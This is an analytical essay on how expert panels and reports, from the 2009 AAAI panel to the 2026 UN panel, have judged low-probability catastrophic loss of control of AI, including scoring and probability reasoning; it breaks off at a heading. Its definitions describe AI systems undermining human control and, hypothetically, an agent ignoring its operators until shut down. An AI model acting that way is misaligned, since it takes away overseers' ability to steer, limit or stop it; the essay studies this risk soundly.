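# How expert consensus reports have handled low-probability catastrophic AI risk

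## What expert panels are asked to judge, and why rare catastrophes are hard for them

In an expert consensus report, a convened group of specialists states what its members jointly believe about a question. Governments and learned societies have long used such reports on climate change and dangerous biological research, and since 2008 they have used them on artificial intelligence (AI). The AI panels have had to decide what to say about the possibility that people lose control of AI systems, with catastrophic results.

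A low-probability catastrophic risk is a possible event that looks unlikely but would do extreme or irreversible harm. Writers on the subject usually put an AI catastrophe in this category, though some experts dispute that its probability is low, which is part of what makes it hard to judge. There are no past catastrophes of this kind to count, and specialists disagree on how one would happen. A panel must still decide whether to address the risk and, if so, what to say about it.

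An expert panel's report depends partly on its charge, the written instructions on what to study and what to leave out, and partly on who can change the text before publication. Both vary a good deal from one kind of body to another.

### Who convenes a panel and who approves its text

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, commissioned the earliest of the AI panels in 2008 to study the field's long-term effects on society. AAAI asked the panel to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including machines that reach or surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, 19 of whom met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Horvitz also co-chaired the panel. The interim report, published that August in *AAAI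 Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), was "from the panel chairs" and carried only their two names. A later AAAI presidential panel, on the future of AI research, reported in March 2025.

A standing academic study grew out of the first panel. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes how the AAAI study had split into three groups, covering near-term concerns, speculative long-term outcomes, and law and ethics. The questions proved too large for a single study, according to AI100, the body that followed. In 2014 Stanford University accepted Horvitz's proposal for a century-long programme. A Standing Committee frames the questions and recruits a new Study Panel every five years to answer them. No government has to approve the result. The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared in 2026 and takes up 12 standing questions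 (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Because these questions are fixed, readers can compare one panel's answers with those of earlier panels.

The legislature, minister or agency that creates a government committee defines its task. An executive body's report normally needs official clearance, while a parliamentary committee approves its own. The US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published an early government committee report on AI, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2016. The United Nations used a similar form when its Secretary-General convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. The group finished its work in 2024 with *Governing AI for Humanity*.

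Intergovernmental assessments differ widely in their rules about the text. The most familiar model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose fact sheet on its procedures distinguishes three levels of endorsement (IPCC, 2024). Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists who drafted it in the room. They adopt the synthesis report section by section, and they accept the long underlying chapters without line-by-line discussion. Governments therefore have the most control over the part that politicians are most likely to read.

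Many governments back the *International AI Safety Report*, but they have much less power over its wording. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The procedures for the first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the Chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Participating countries nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Members who still disagree near the end may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

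The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* contrasts the panel's annual reports with the IPCC's cycles of six to seven years. It adds that the short thematic briefs the panel issues between annual reports get less scientific scrutiny.

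A report described as a consensus may contain claims that some of its contributors don't endorse. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its Preliminary Report as a broad consensus and expects no member to endorse every point. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government, although the Chair has ultimate responsibility for it. This matters more for a statement about the chance of catastrophe than for one about, say, data-centre investment, because a probability is somebody's judgement and readers may not be able to tell whose it is.

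Some documents come out of conferences. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) set out research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. Its contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed a second meeting in May 2026.

Surveys and signed statements don't use a panel. In a survey, the researchers choose the questions and each respondent answers alone, with no need to reach agreement. Katja Grace and colleagues published the largest of the well-known surveys of AI researchers in January 2024. For a signed statement, someone drafts a text, usually very short, and people either sign it or don't. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the best-known example, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, in May 2023.

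| Date | Document | Type |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | Horvitz and Selman, interim report of the AAAI panel | Professional society's panel |
| September 2016 | AI100, first report | Standing academic study |
| October 2016 | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | Government committee |
| September 2021 | AI100, second report | Standing academic study |
| May 2023 | *Statement on AI Risk* | Signed statement |
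| January 2024 | Grace and colleagues, survey of AI researchers | Survey |
| May 2024 | *International AI Safety Report*, interim version | Intergovernmental assessment |
| September 2024 | *Governing AI for Humanity* | UN advisory body |
| January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report*, first edition | Intergovernmental assessment |
| March 2025 | AAAI panel on the future of AI research | Professional society's panel |
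| 2025 | Song and colleagues, *Singapore Consensus* | Conference document |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, second edition | Intergovernmental assessment |
| July 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Preliminary Report | Intergovernmental assessment |
| 2026 | *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Conference document |
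| September 2026 | UN panel, first thematic brief | Intergovernmental assessment |
| November 2026 | AI100, third report | Standing academic study |

### What the panels are judging

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control roughly as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. They limit their discussion to "active" cases, where the systems themselves undermine control, and set aside "passive" cases, where people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. For active loss of control to occur, they write, the systems must have the capabilities to undermine control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed them somewhere that gives them the opportunity.

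The UN panel's September 2026 brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses a looser definition, under which control is lost once people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it off. This definition doesn't consider how hard recovery would be. An agent that ignored its operators for a weekend, until engineers shut it down, might well meet the UN definition but would not meet the stricter one. Two experts could therefore give very different probabilities simply because they had different events in mind. Both definitions cover more than human extinction, which is only the most extreme outcome.

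Even when the event is clearly defined, the experts face deep uncertainty, meaning they cannot agree on how to model a process or on the probabilities of its outcomes. An insurer who prices fire cover doesn't know which house will burn, but has a long record of fires and a fair idea of how they start. Nobody has either for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to differing expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. More data on today's systems will narrow some of this disagreement, but much of it is about how far findings from those systems apply to stronger ones, which the data will not settle.

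### Four ways of handling the risk

A panel can call the risk remote, as the AAAI panel did in 2009. This gives policymakers a judgement that they can act on and that events can prove wrong. But "remote" or "unlikely" can mean one chance in a million or one in fifty, and a government would want to treat those very differently.

A panel may leave a catastrophic risk out of its report because its members think the risk negligible, because they cannot agree, or because their mandate excludes it, and it is difficult to tell which from the omission alone. The UN panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain, so its reports exclude a loss of control over weapons, however likely its members think it is. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered.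 That change does not show that they think privacy trivial, just as a panel's silence about catastrophe does not show that it thinks the risk negligible.

A panel can report that experts disagree, and sometimes it must. The UK government's procedures for the first *International AI Safety Report*, for example, required the writers to acknowledge where and why the wider expert community was divided. Such a statement is usually accurate, but it doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is, because it would be just as true if the real chance were one in a thousand or one in three.

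The panel can also estimate a probability. This requires a precisely defined event, a deadline, and a procedure for collecting individual estimates and, if the panel wants a single figure, combining them. Surveys and forecasting projects do this routinely, but panels that have to agree on a joint text have mostly avoided it.

The four can mix within one document, and some cases fall between them. The UN panel's September brief neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that systems will stay controllable. Still, a panel's choice among the four largely determines whether anyone can later say how well it did.

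### Why rare events are hard to score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful (one who gives the yearly average every morning will be well calibrated too), so researchers also score forecasts one at a time. A common measure is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

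Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible.

If nothing happens, a forecast of 2% scores 0.02², or 0.0004, which is nearly perfect. If the event occurs, it scores 0.98², or 0.9604, which is close to the worst possible. Neither result is much evidence of whether 2% was the right figure. Events with a true chance of 2% happen one time in fifty, and the event would probably not occur whether its true chance was 0.1%, 2% or 10%.

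If an event's true chance is p and a panel's forecast is f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is noise that no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for getting the chance wrong. It is zero when f equals p, so forecasters do best over many forecasts by stating their real beliefs. For rare events, though, the penalty is small compared with the noise, so the score is a weak signal of error. If the true chance is 5% and a panel says 1%, the noise term is 0.0475, and the penalty for understating the danger fivefold is 0.0016.

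Repeated forecasts help show whether a panel is accurate, but slowly. Suppose the panel makes twenty independent forecasts of 1% each, and none of the events happens. The probability of this result is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, if the true rate is 1%, and 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, if the true rate is 5%. A panel that understates every risk by a factor of five therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no events. In that case its average Brier score, 0.0001, is also better than the 0.0025 of a rival who correctly said 5% each time. An observer who began with even odds on the two rates would then be about 70% confident in the lower one. It takes 59 forecasts in a row without an event before the probability of that result falls below 5% for a true rate of 5%, and 299 for a true rate of 1%.

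The assumption of independence is also optimistic. A handful of companies build the leading AI systems by similar methods, so twenty forecasts about those systems will tend to be right or wrong together and provide less information than twenty independent forecasts would.

A one-off catastrophe provides no series of outcomes to check forecasts against. Nobody can score a forecast until the catastrophe happens or the forecast's deadline passes, and the worst catastrophes might leave no one to do the scoring. If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, the odds favoring a 1% estimate over a 5% estimate rise by only about 4%.

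People can, however, check claims about the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks AI agents can carry out on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was citing a study that put the doubling time for certain software tasks at four to seven months. Such claims come with a measure and a date, so people can check them within a year or two. A good record on them is a reason to take a panel more seriously, but it doesn't test the panel's judgment about the last step. A panel could forecast capabilities very well and still be wrong about whether a company would notice a misbehaving system in time to stop it.

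## The view that the risk is remote and panels should say so

The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009 thought a large-scale loss of control unlikely and wanted scientists to tell the public so. A White House committee, a House of Lords committee and a second AAAI panel later expressed related doubts, though some of them judged only how soon, or by what route, machines would match human intelligence, and not the chance of catastrophe.

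### The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

AAAI asked Horvitz and Selman's panel to review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", and to address the myths and "potential realities" behind people's anxieties about the long-term future. It also asked for predictions and for ideas about what researchers could do in advance to improve the outcome. Most of the members were senior AI researchers, including Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich in machine learning, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, Andrew Ng of Stanford, and Oren Etzioni, who later ran the Allen Institute for AI. Margaret Boden came from cognitive science.

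The study had three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on the pace of progress and concerns about control, Milind Tambe the one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz the one on ethics and law. The members talked by email and phone for several months before meeting at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly for its association with the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman presented the study at a large AI conference in July 2009, and the programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), still listed the subgroup on nature and timing. The interim report a month later listed instead a subgroup on shorter-term challenges, such as privacy and the criminal use of AI. The chairs published no estimate of when any major advance would come.

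McAllester's subgroup reviewed popular fears and earlier writing about an "intelligence explosion", an idea proposed by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, which then design even better ones. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup suggested that scientists explain to people outside the field "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and their reasons for feeling comfortable, and draw attention back to problems that people could act on sooner. Members also agreed on the value of more research into understanding and verifying the behavior of complex computer systems to minimize unexpected outcomes.

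These recommendations are slightly at odds. Some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, and the chairs expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. Yet the panel proposed to reassure the public about an event whose likelihood it thought researchers should study further. That is defensible, since one can be fairly sure something is improbable without knowing how improbable. But the chairs gave no probability or time span, so readers can't tell whether "low likelihood" referred to the next ten years or the next hundred. They also didn't explain why the scientists were comfortable.

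The panel also did not name anyone who disagreed, although the word "overall" suggests that someone did. McAllester may have been one of the dissenters. According to the Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Pittsburgh newspaper reported that he thought it inevitable that intelligent machines would become able to design and build smarter versions of themselves. That is not a prediction of catastrophe, and he may have expected it to take a very long time. Still, McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, apparently accepted a premise that the panel as a whole doubted, and the joint text does not show this.

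Part of the panel's purpose was to answer other people's claims. Horvitz said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that computer scientists would eventually have to make some statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that members had found them too alarmist. He wrote that the general feeling was that the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds.

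The newspaper expected a full report before the end of 2009, and the chairs called their report interim, but no final report seems to have followed. In 2026, AAAI's page on the study still had only the chairs' report and the slides from the July briefing. The panel's published judgement on loss of control therefore consists of a few paragraphs from its two chairs.

### Later statements in Washington and London

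In their October 2016 covering letter to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, John Holdren and Megan Smith, two of President Obama's advisers, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence at or above the human level within 20 years. The council agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI (a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks) was at least decades away.

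Those are forecasts about capability. On the danger, the council concluded that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that, in the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If that is right, a government can act sensibly without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. But anyone who thought the danger real and fairly close would probably disagree, because they might want limits on AI development that nobody else would think necessary.

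The council also cited a survey that fits poorly with the covering letter. Half of the AI researchers surveyed put the chance of human-level general AI by 2040 at 50% or more, according to the passage in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The letter's 20-year period ended in 2036, four years earlier. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and its footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. The letter's "very unlikely" was at one end of a wide disagreement that the letter did not mention.

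AAAI had sent the White House its own views that summer. It wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described it in *Superintelligence*, and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". Yet AAAI also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. The 2009 panel had also been reassuring about the extreme outcome but concerned about ordinary failures.

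Some readers thought the White House had been too reassuring. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected that officials knew they were understating AI's importance and did so to avoid alarming people. Although this was a guess about motive, it points to a difficulty for any body that tries to both inform and calm the public, because readers who suspect it of trying to calm them will discount what it tells them.

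The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* drew on an inquiry into how the technology was likely to develop over three years. The committee reported in February 2024 that the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Its main conclusion, quoted in IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, was that it was "almost certain" existential risks would not manifest within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within a decade.

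This wording is clearly better than the 2009 wording because readers can check it in 2027 and again in 2034, but it is still imprecise. On the standard scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. By that scale, the committee allowed a 10% to 20% chance of an existential risk materialising within ten years, which is surely far more than it intended. The committee's report also mentioned a "non-zero likelihood" of such risks. In a debate that November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, Lord Strasburger took this to mean a remote chance and said the three-year assurance was not very comforting to people who hoped to live longer than that.

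The House of Lords (2024) committee treated existential risk separately from catastrophic risk and thought fears for human existence were exaggerated. For catastrophic risk, it used the government's threshold of more than 1,000 deaths or damage in the tens of billions of pounds, and it expected the most immediate security risks over the next three years to fall well below that level. It did not rule out catastrophe on that smaller scale, though, and according to Decision Marketing's *Govt’s AI apocalypse fears ‘put UK tech goldrush at risk’*, it called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models.

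The second AAAI panel made a narrower claim. Most respondents to its survey doubted that language models would reach artificial general intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Francesca Rossi chaired the panel's 24 researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and surveyed 475 others, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) devoted one of 17 chapters to ethics and safety and another to artificial general intelligence. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and just over half were in North America, so the answers may not represent researchers at the companies that build the largest models. A researcher who doubts that language models will reach general intelligence can still expect another method to get there, and can also believe that a system well short of it could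 escape control.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Etzioni, who had sat on the 2009 panel, tried to support the sceptical view with a survey, which AI Impacts describes in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 AAAI sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, people it has honoured for long records of contributions to the field. The question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, and it included Bostrom's definition of the term, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

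| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In *MIT Technology Review* that September, Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Because 74 of the 80 respondents had chosen "more than 25 years" or "never", he concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity.

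Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey had not asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he was worried. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They pointed out that the same results would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also cited Bostrom's survey of highly cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

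In his published response, Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. He said that time would tell, but did not address the point about timing.

Dafoe and Russell are right about what the poll measured. It is decent evidence that few leading researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence within 25 years, although most of the Fellows did not reply. The option "in more than 25 years" covered predictions as different as 2045 and 2500. The 20 who answered "never" had no reason to expect a threat from superintelligence, but the poll did not measure whether the other 60 thought the danger was grave or trivial.

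### Why a panel might call the risk remote

The panel had a good case for its view in 2009. Nobody could describe in engineering terms how a computer program would escape its operators' control and stay out of it. Most systems did one job. Robots could not really see or hear, as Selman later put it, and the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005 had driven around "blind". People who warned about an intelligence explosion could offer only a chain of suppositions about machines that did not exist, whereas an astronomer who warns about an asteroid can point to its orbit. In a lecture, Etzioni quoted Ng, another member of the 2009 panel, who compared working to stop AI from turning evil to disrupting the space programme to prevent overpopulation on Mars.

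The field's history also favoured caution about dramatic forecasts, since for about half a century an expert who discounted every announcement of imminent thinking machines would usually have been right. The National Science and Technology Council recalled that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade. They took 40 years to do so. Forecasts about automatic translation had been just as rash. Horvitz and Selman noted that AI researchers themselves called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, whereas the biologists of 1975 had suddenly gained a new ability to alter genes.

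Needless fear can also do harm. Horvitz argued in 2014 that delays in bringing useful AI into healthcare and transport were already costing lives, and asked whether anxiety about loss of control might slow or even shut down important research. He wanted scientists to address such anxieties "even if they are unwarranted", since study might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardens, as it had over genetically modified food. If most members of a panel privately think a danger is remote but don't say so, the public will hear mainly from people who are alarmed.

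These are good reasons for a panel to state its view, but they are weaker as evidence that the view is correct. Simon's prediction came true 30 years late, when a computer beat the world chess champion. His error shows that AI can arrive later than expected, which has little bearing on whether it will be safe. Steady progress is a poor guide when somebody finds a new method. Dafoe and Russell gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The lack of a known mechanism is stronger evidence the harder people have looked for one, and in 2009 the panel itself was still asking for the basic research. Scientists have a duty to correct public fear only where it is mistaken, so that duty is not evidence that the risk is low.

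### The chance that the argument is unsound

A panel's argument that a risk is remote may contain a mistake its members haven't noticed. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out how this possibility affects estimates of very small probabilities. Their main example was the safety of particle accelerators, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

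Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Experts who calculate a tiny probability have calculated P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if their argument holds. What a government needs is P(X), the chance of catastrophe all told:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a panel puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. A careful reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the panel's argument is unsound, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 × 0.000001, or just under one in a million, to the reader's estimate. The possibility that it is unsound contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the panel's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

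According to Ord and colleagues, doubt about an argument raises the total when P(X|A) is extremely small, because practically any value of P(X|not A) will be larger. Doubt should lower an extremely high estimate, and it makes little difference to one in the middle. If a panel's "low likelihood" meant 1%, the reader's doubts in the example would leave the total at 1%. The correction is large only if a panel meant something like one in a million, and the 2009 panel never indicated which it meant.

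Ord and colleagues give evidence from several fields that P(not A), the chance that an argument is unsound, is rarely negligible. They cite an estimate that, if every biomedical journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do, between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted. Serious flaws must be more common, because many never lead to a retraction. They divide the possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from within. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

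Their closest parallel is the safety assessment of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. The collider ran for five years on the basis of a report that relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind had never destroyed the Earth. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can only observe a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this flaw in 2005, repaired the argument, and still found that the risk was tiny. But competent physicists had missed the flaw in a field with far better theories than anyone has for the behaviour of future AI systems.

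The 2009 panel made no calculations, so any error in its reasoning is more likely to lie in its theory or model. Its members' lack of concern depended on AI continuing to advance at about the pace they were used to, and on nobody finding a way for systems to improve themselves quickly. A 1% chance of error seems too low for such assumptions about the long-term future of a technology. If the chance were 10%, the total in the example would rise to about one in 1,000.

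### The missing anchor

The total depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and no evidence establishes that number. The table keeps the panel's estimate at one in a million and varies P(X|not A) and the chance that the argument fails.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Total, if there is a 1% chance that it is unsound | Total, if there is a 10% chance that it is unsound |
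|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The highest total is about 5,000 times the lowest. A sceptic can fairly object that the reader who chose 1% and 1% has more or less chosen the answer, and that the same method would give almost any feared outcome a one-in-10,000 chance.

The philosopher David Thorstad made a similar complaint in a 2025 blog post, Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He criticized people who defend large claims about the far future by giving them a 1% chance and multiplying by enormous stakes, and he called such figures "manufactured probabilities". He argued that anyone can invent more of these claims, for example that everyone will have to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Most of the claims exclude one another, so most must have minute probabilities, and someone who wants to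 give one as much as 1% has to argue for it. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* draws a related distinction between the known odds of a roulette wheel in a well-regulated casino and a gambler's uncertainty about whether an unfamiliar wheel is fair. P(X|not A) is of the second kind. The essay defends rounding some tiny probabilities down to zero.

Richard Yetter Chappell, the philosopher whose argument Thorstad was criticising, replied beneath the post that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad could not treat his own starting point as the default and expect everyone else to argue against it. Chappell also thought that refusing to assign a probability amounts in practice to assigning zero.

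Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. They replied that nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so and the two dangers cancel out. Loss of control is different because the 2009 panel had a proposed mechanism to consider. Although members found it implausible, it was a reason to worry about building very capable AI systems and gave no matching reason to worry about not building them. That is enough to rule out treating the two courses as equally dangerous, but it does not justify an estimate of 1%.

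They also conceded that "we really have very little idea" what value to give P(X|not A), but their use of the formula doesn't require one. They started from the largest risk that people would accept and worked backwards to what the experts would have to show. Suppose a government will tolerate at most a one in 100,000 chance of an AI catastrophe, and thinks a panel's reassuring argument is 90% likely to be sound. Then the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails must be below one in 10,000. To justify a figure that low, the panel needs a second argument that would still hold if the first one failed.

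Physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. First, any black holes it made would quickly decay. Second, black holes that didn't decay should also be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case natural ones would already have done visible damage. Third, the survival of dense old stars ruled out the remaining dangerous cases. Ord and colleagues thought even these arguments were insufficient on their own, given the stakes. The AAAI panel published only the outline of a single argument.

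## The view that panels should put present and near-term effects first

A panel that concentrates on what AI is doing now, or will probably do within a few years, doesn't have to defend an estimate of a remote catastrophe. People who favour this approach think experts are most useful where there is evidence to examine, and that governments can usually act on the findings. They can believe this and still think loss of control is possible. AI100, the Stanford study that grew out of the 2009 AAAI panel, is the best case to look at because its panels have reported three times in a decade when the technology changed enormously.

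### How the first panel's subject narrowed

Loss of control was on AI100's agenda from the start. Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, suggested 18 topics for its panels, including "Loss of control of AI systems". He asked whether it was possible, how it might happen, and what research would help people understand it or make it less likely. Another topic was how to specify and verify that an autonomous system will behave safely in unforeseen situations, and he noted that progress on this would also be relevant to loss of control. But he expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work to keep outweighing the concerns some people had raised.

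The memo left the Standing Committee free to focus each study. Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee, and Peter Stone, who chaired the first panel, explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) how the committee chose that panel's subject. The committee had expected to have several years to prepare, but shortened the schedule because AI was entering daily life so quickly. It considered surveying the whole field or studying a single technology, and settled on "AI and Life in 2030". It then limited the study to cities, and later to North American cities, because the panel would not have time to deal with the variety of cities elsewhere. The 17 panel members chose eight areas of city life, from transportation and healthcare to entertainment. The reasons Grosz and Stone give for these choices do not concern catastrophic risk, but the choices left no obvious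 place for it in the study.

AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel's reason was that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future. The panel also thought near-term systems were unlikely to choose on their own to harm people, although people could use them to do harm.

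These claims are limited, since the panel was looking ahead only to 2030 and a threat that is not imminent can still be serious. The panel's reason is also weaker than it looks, because a machine without goals of its own can be hard to control if somebody gives it a badly specified one. In its overview, however, AI100 went well beyond its period and said that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". A study of city life up to 2030 could not support a claim about what is possible at any date.

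According to Grosz and Stone, the panel gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment. Much of what the press was printing about robots probably deserved this treatment. But if a panel sets pessimistic positions aside beforehand, its lack of concern is not a finding about them, and readers can't tell which positions it set aside. Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that a "general purpose AI" capability, which could make any device more intelligent, "remains science fiction".

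### The 2021 answer on dangers

*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes the second panel's report, in which 17 authors, chaired by Michael Littman of Brown University, answered 14 questions, including one about the most pressing dangers of AI.

AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) raises loss of control in its second sentence. As AI systems become more capable and society relies on them more, the panel wrote, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". The next sentence mentions research on making systems depend less on explicit objectives, which people easily specify wrongly. These two sentences cite Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* and a progress report from Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The panel then named machines that can spy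 and kill at scale as a particularly visible danger.

The rest of a long answer concerns four dangers that already existed:

- "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can fix any social problem;
- courts and police treating statistical predictions about people as facts;
- disinformation and its effect on democracy;
- discrimination and error in medicine.

The panel supported its claims with examples. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool in 2018 because it was biased against women. An audit of another hiring tool found that the two factors the tool most strongly associated with good job performance were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse.

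In this answer, AI100 gave no probability, timeframe or mechanism for loss of control, and it didn't mention human extinction or indicate whether the panel's members disagreed. It also didn't repeat the 2016 panel's assurance, so the tone changed between the two reports, but readers can't tell how far the experts' judgement did. The panel wrote that the implications of losing control had become "more concerning", which it could have written whether it thought the chance was rising, falling or too uncertain to judge. Stanford HAI, the university institute that administers AI100, gave algorithmic discrimination and the use of AI for deliberate deception as its examples of risk when it summarized the report.

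### The 2026 report

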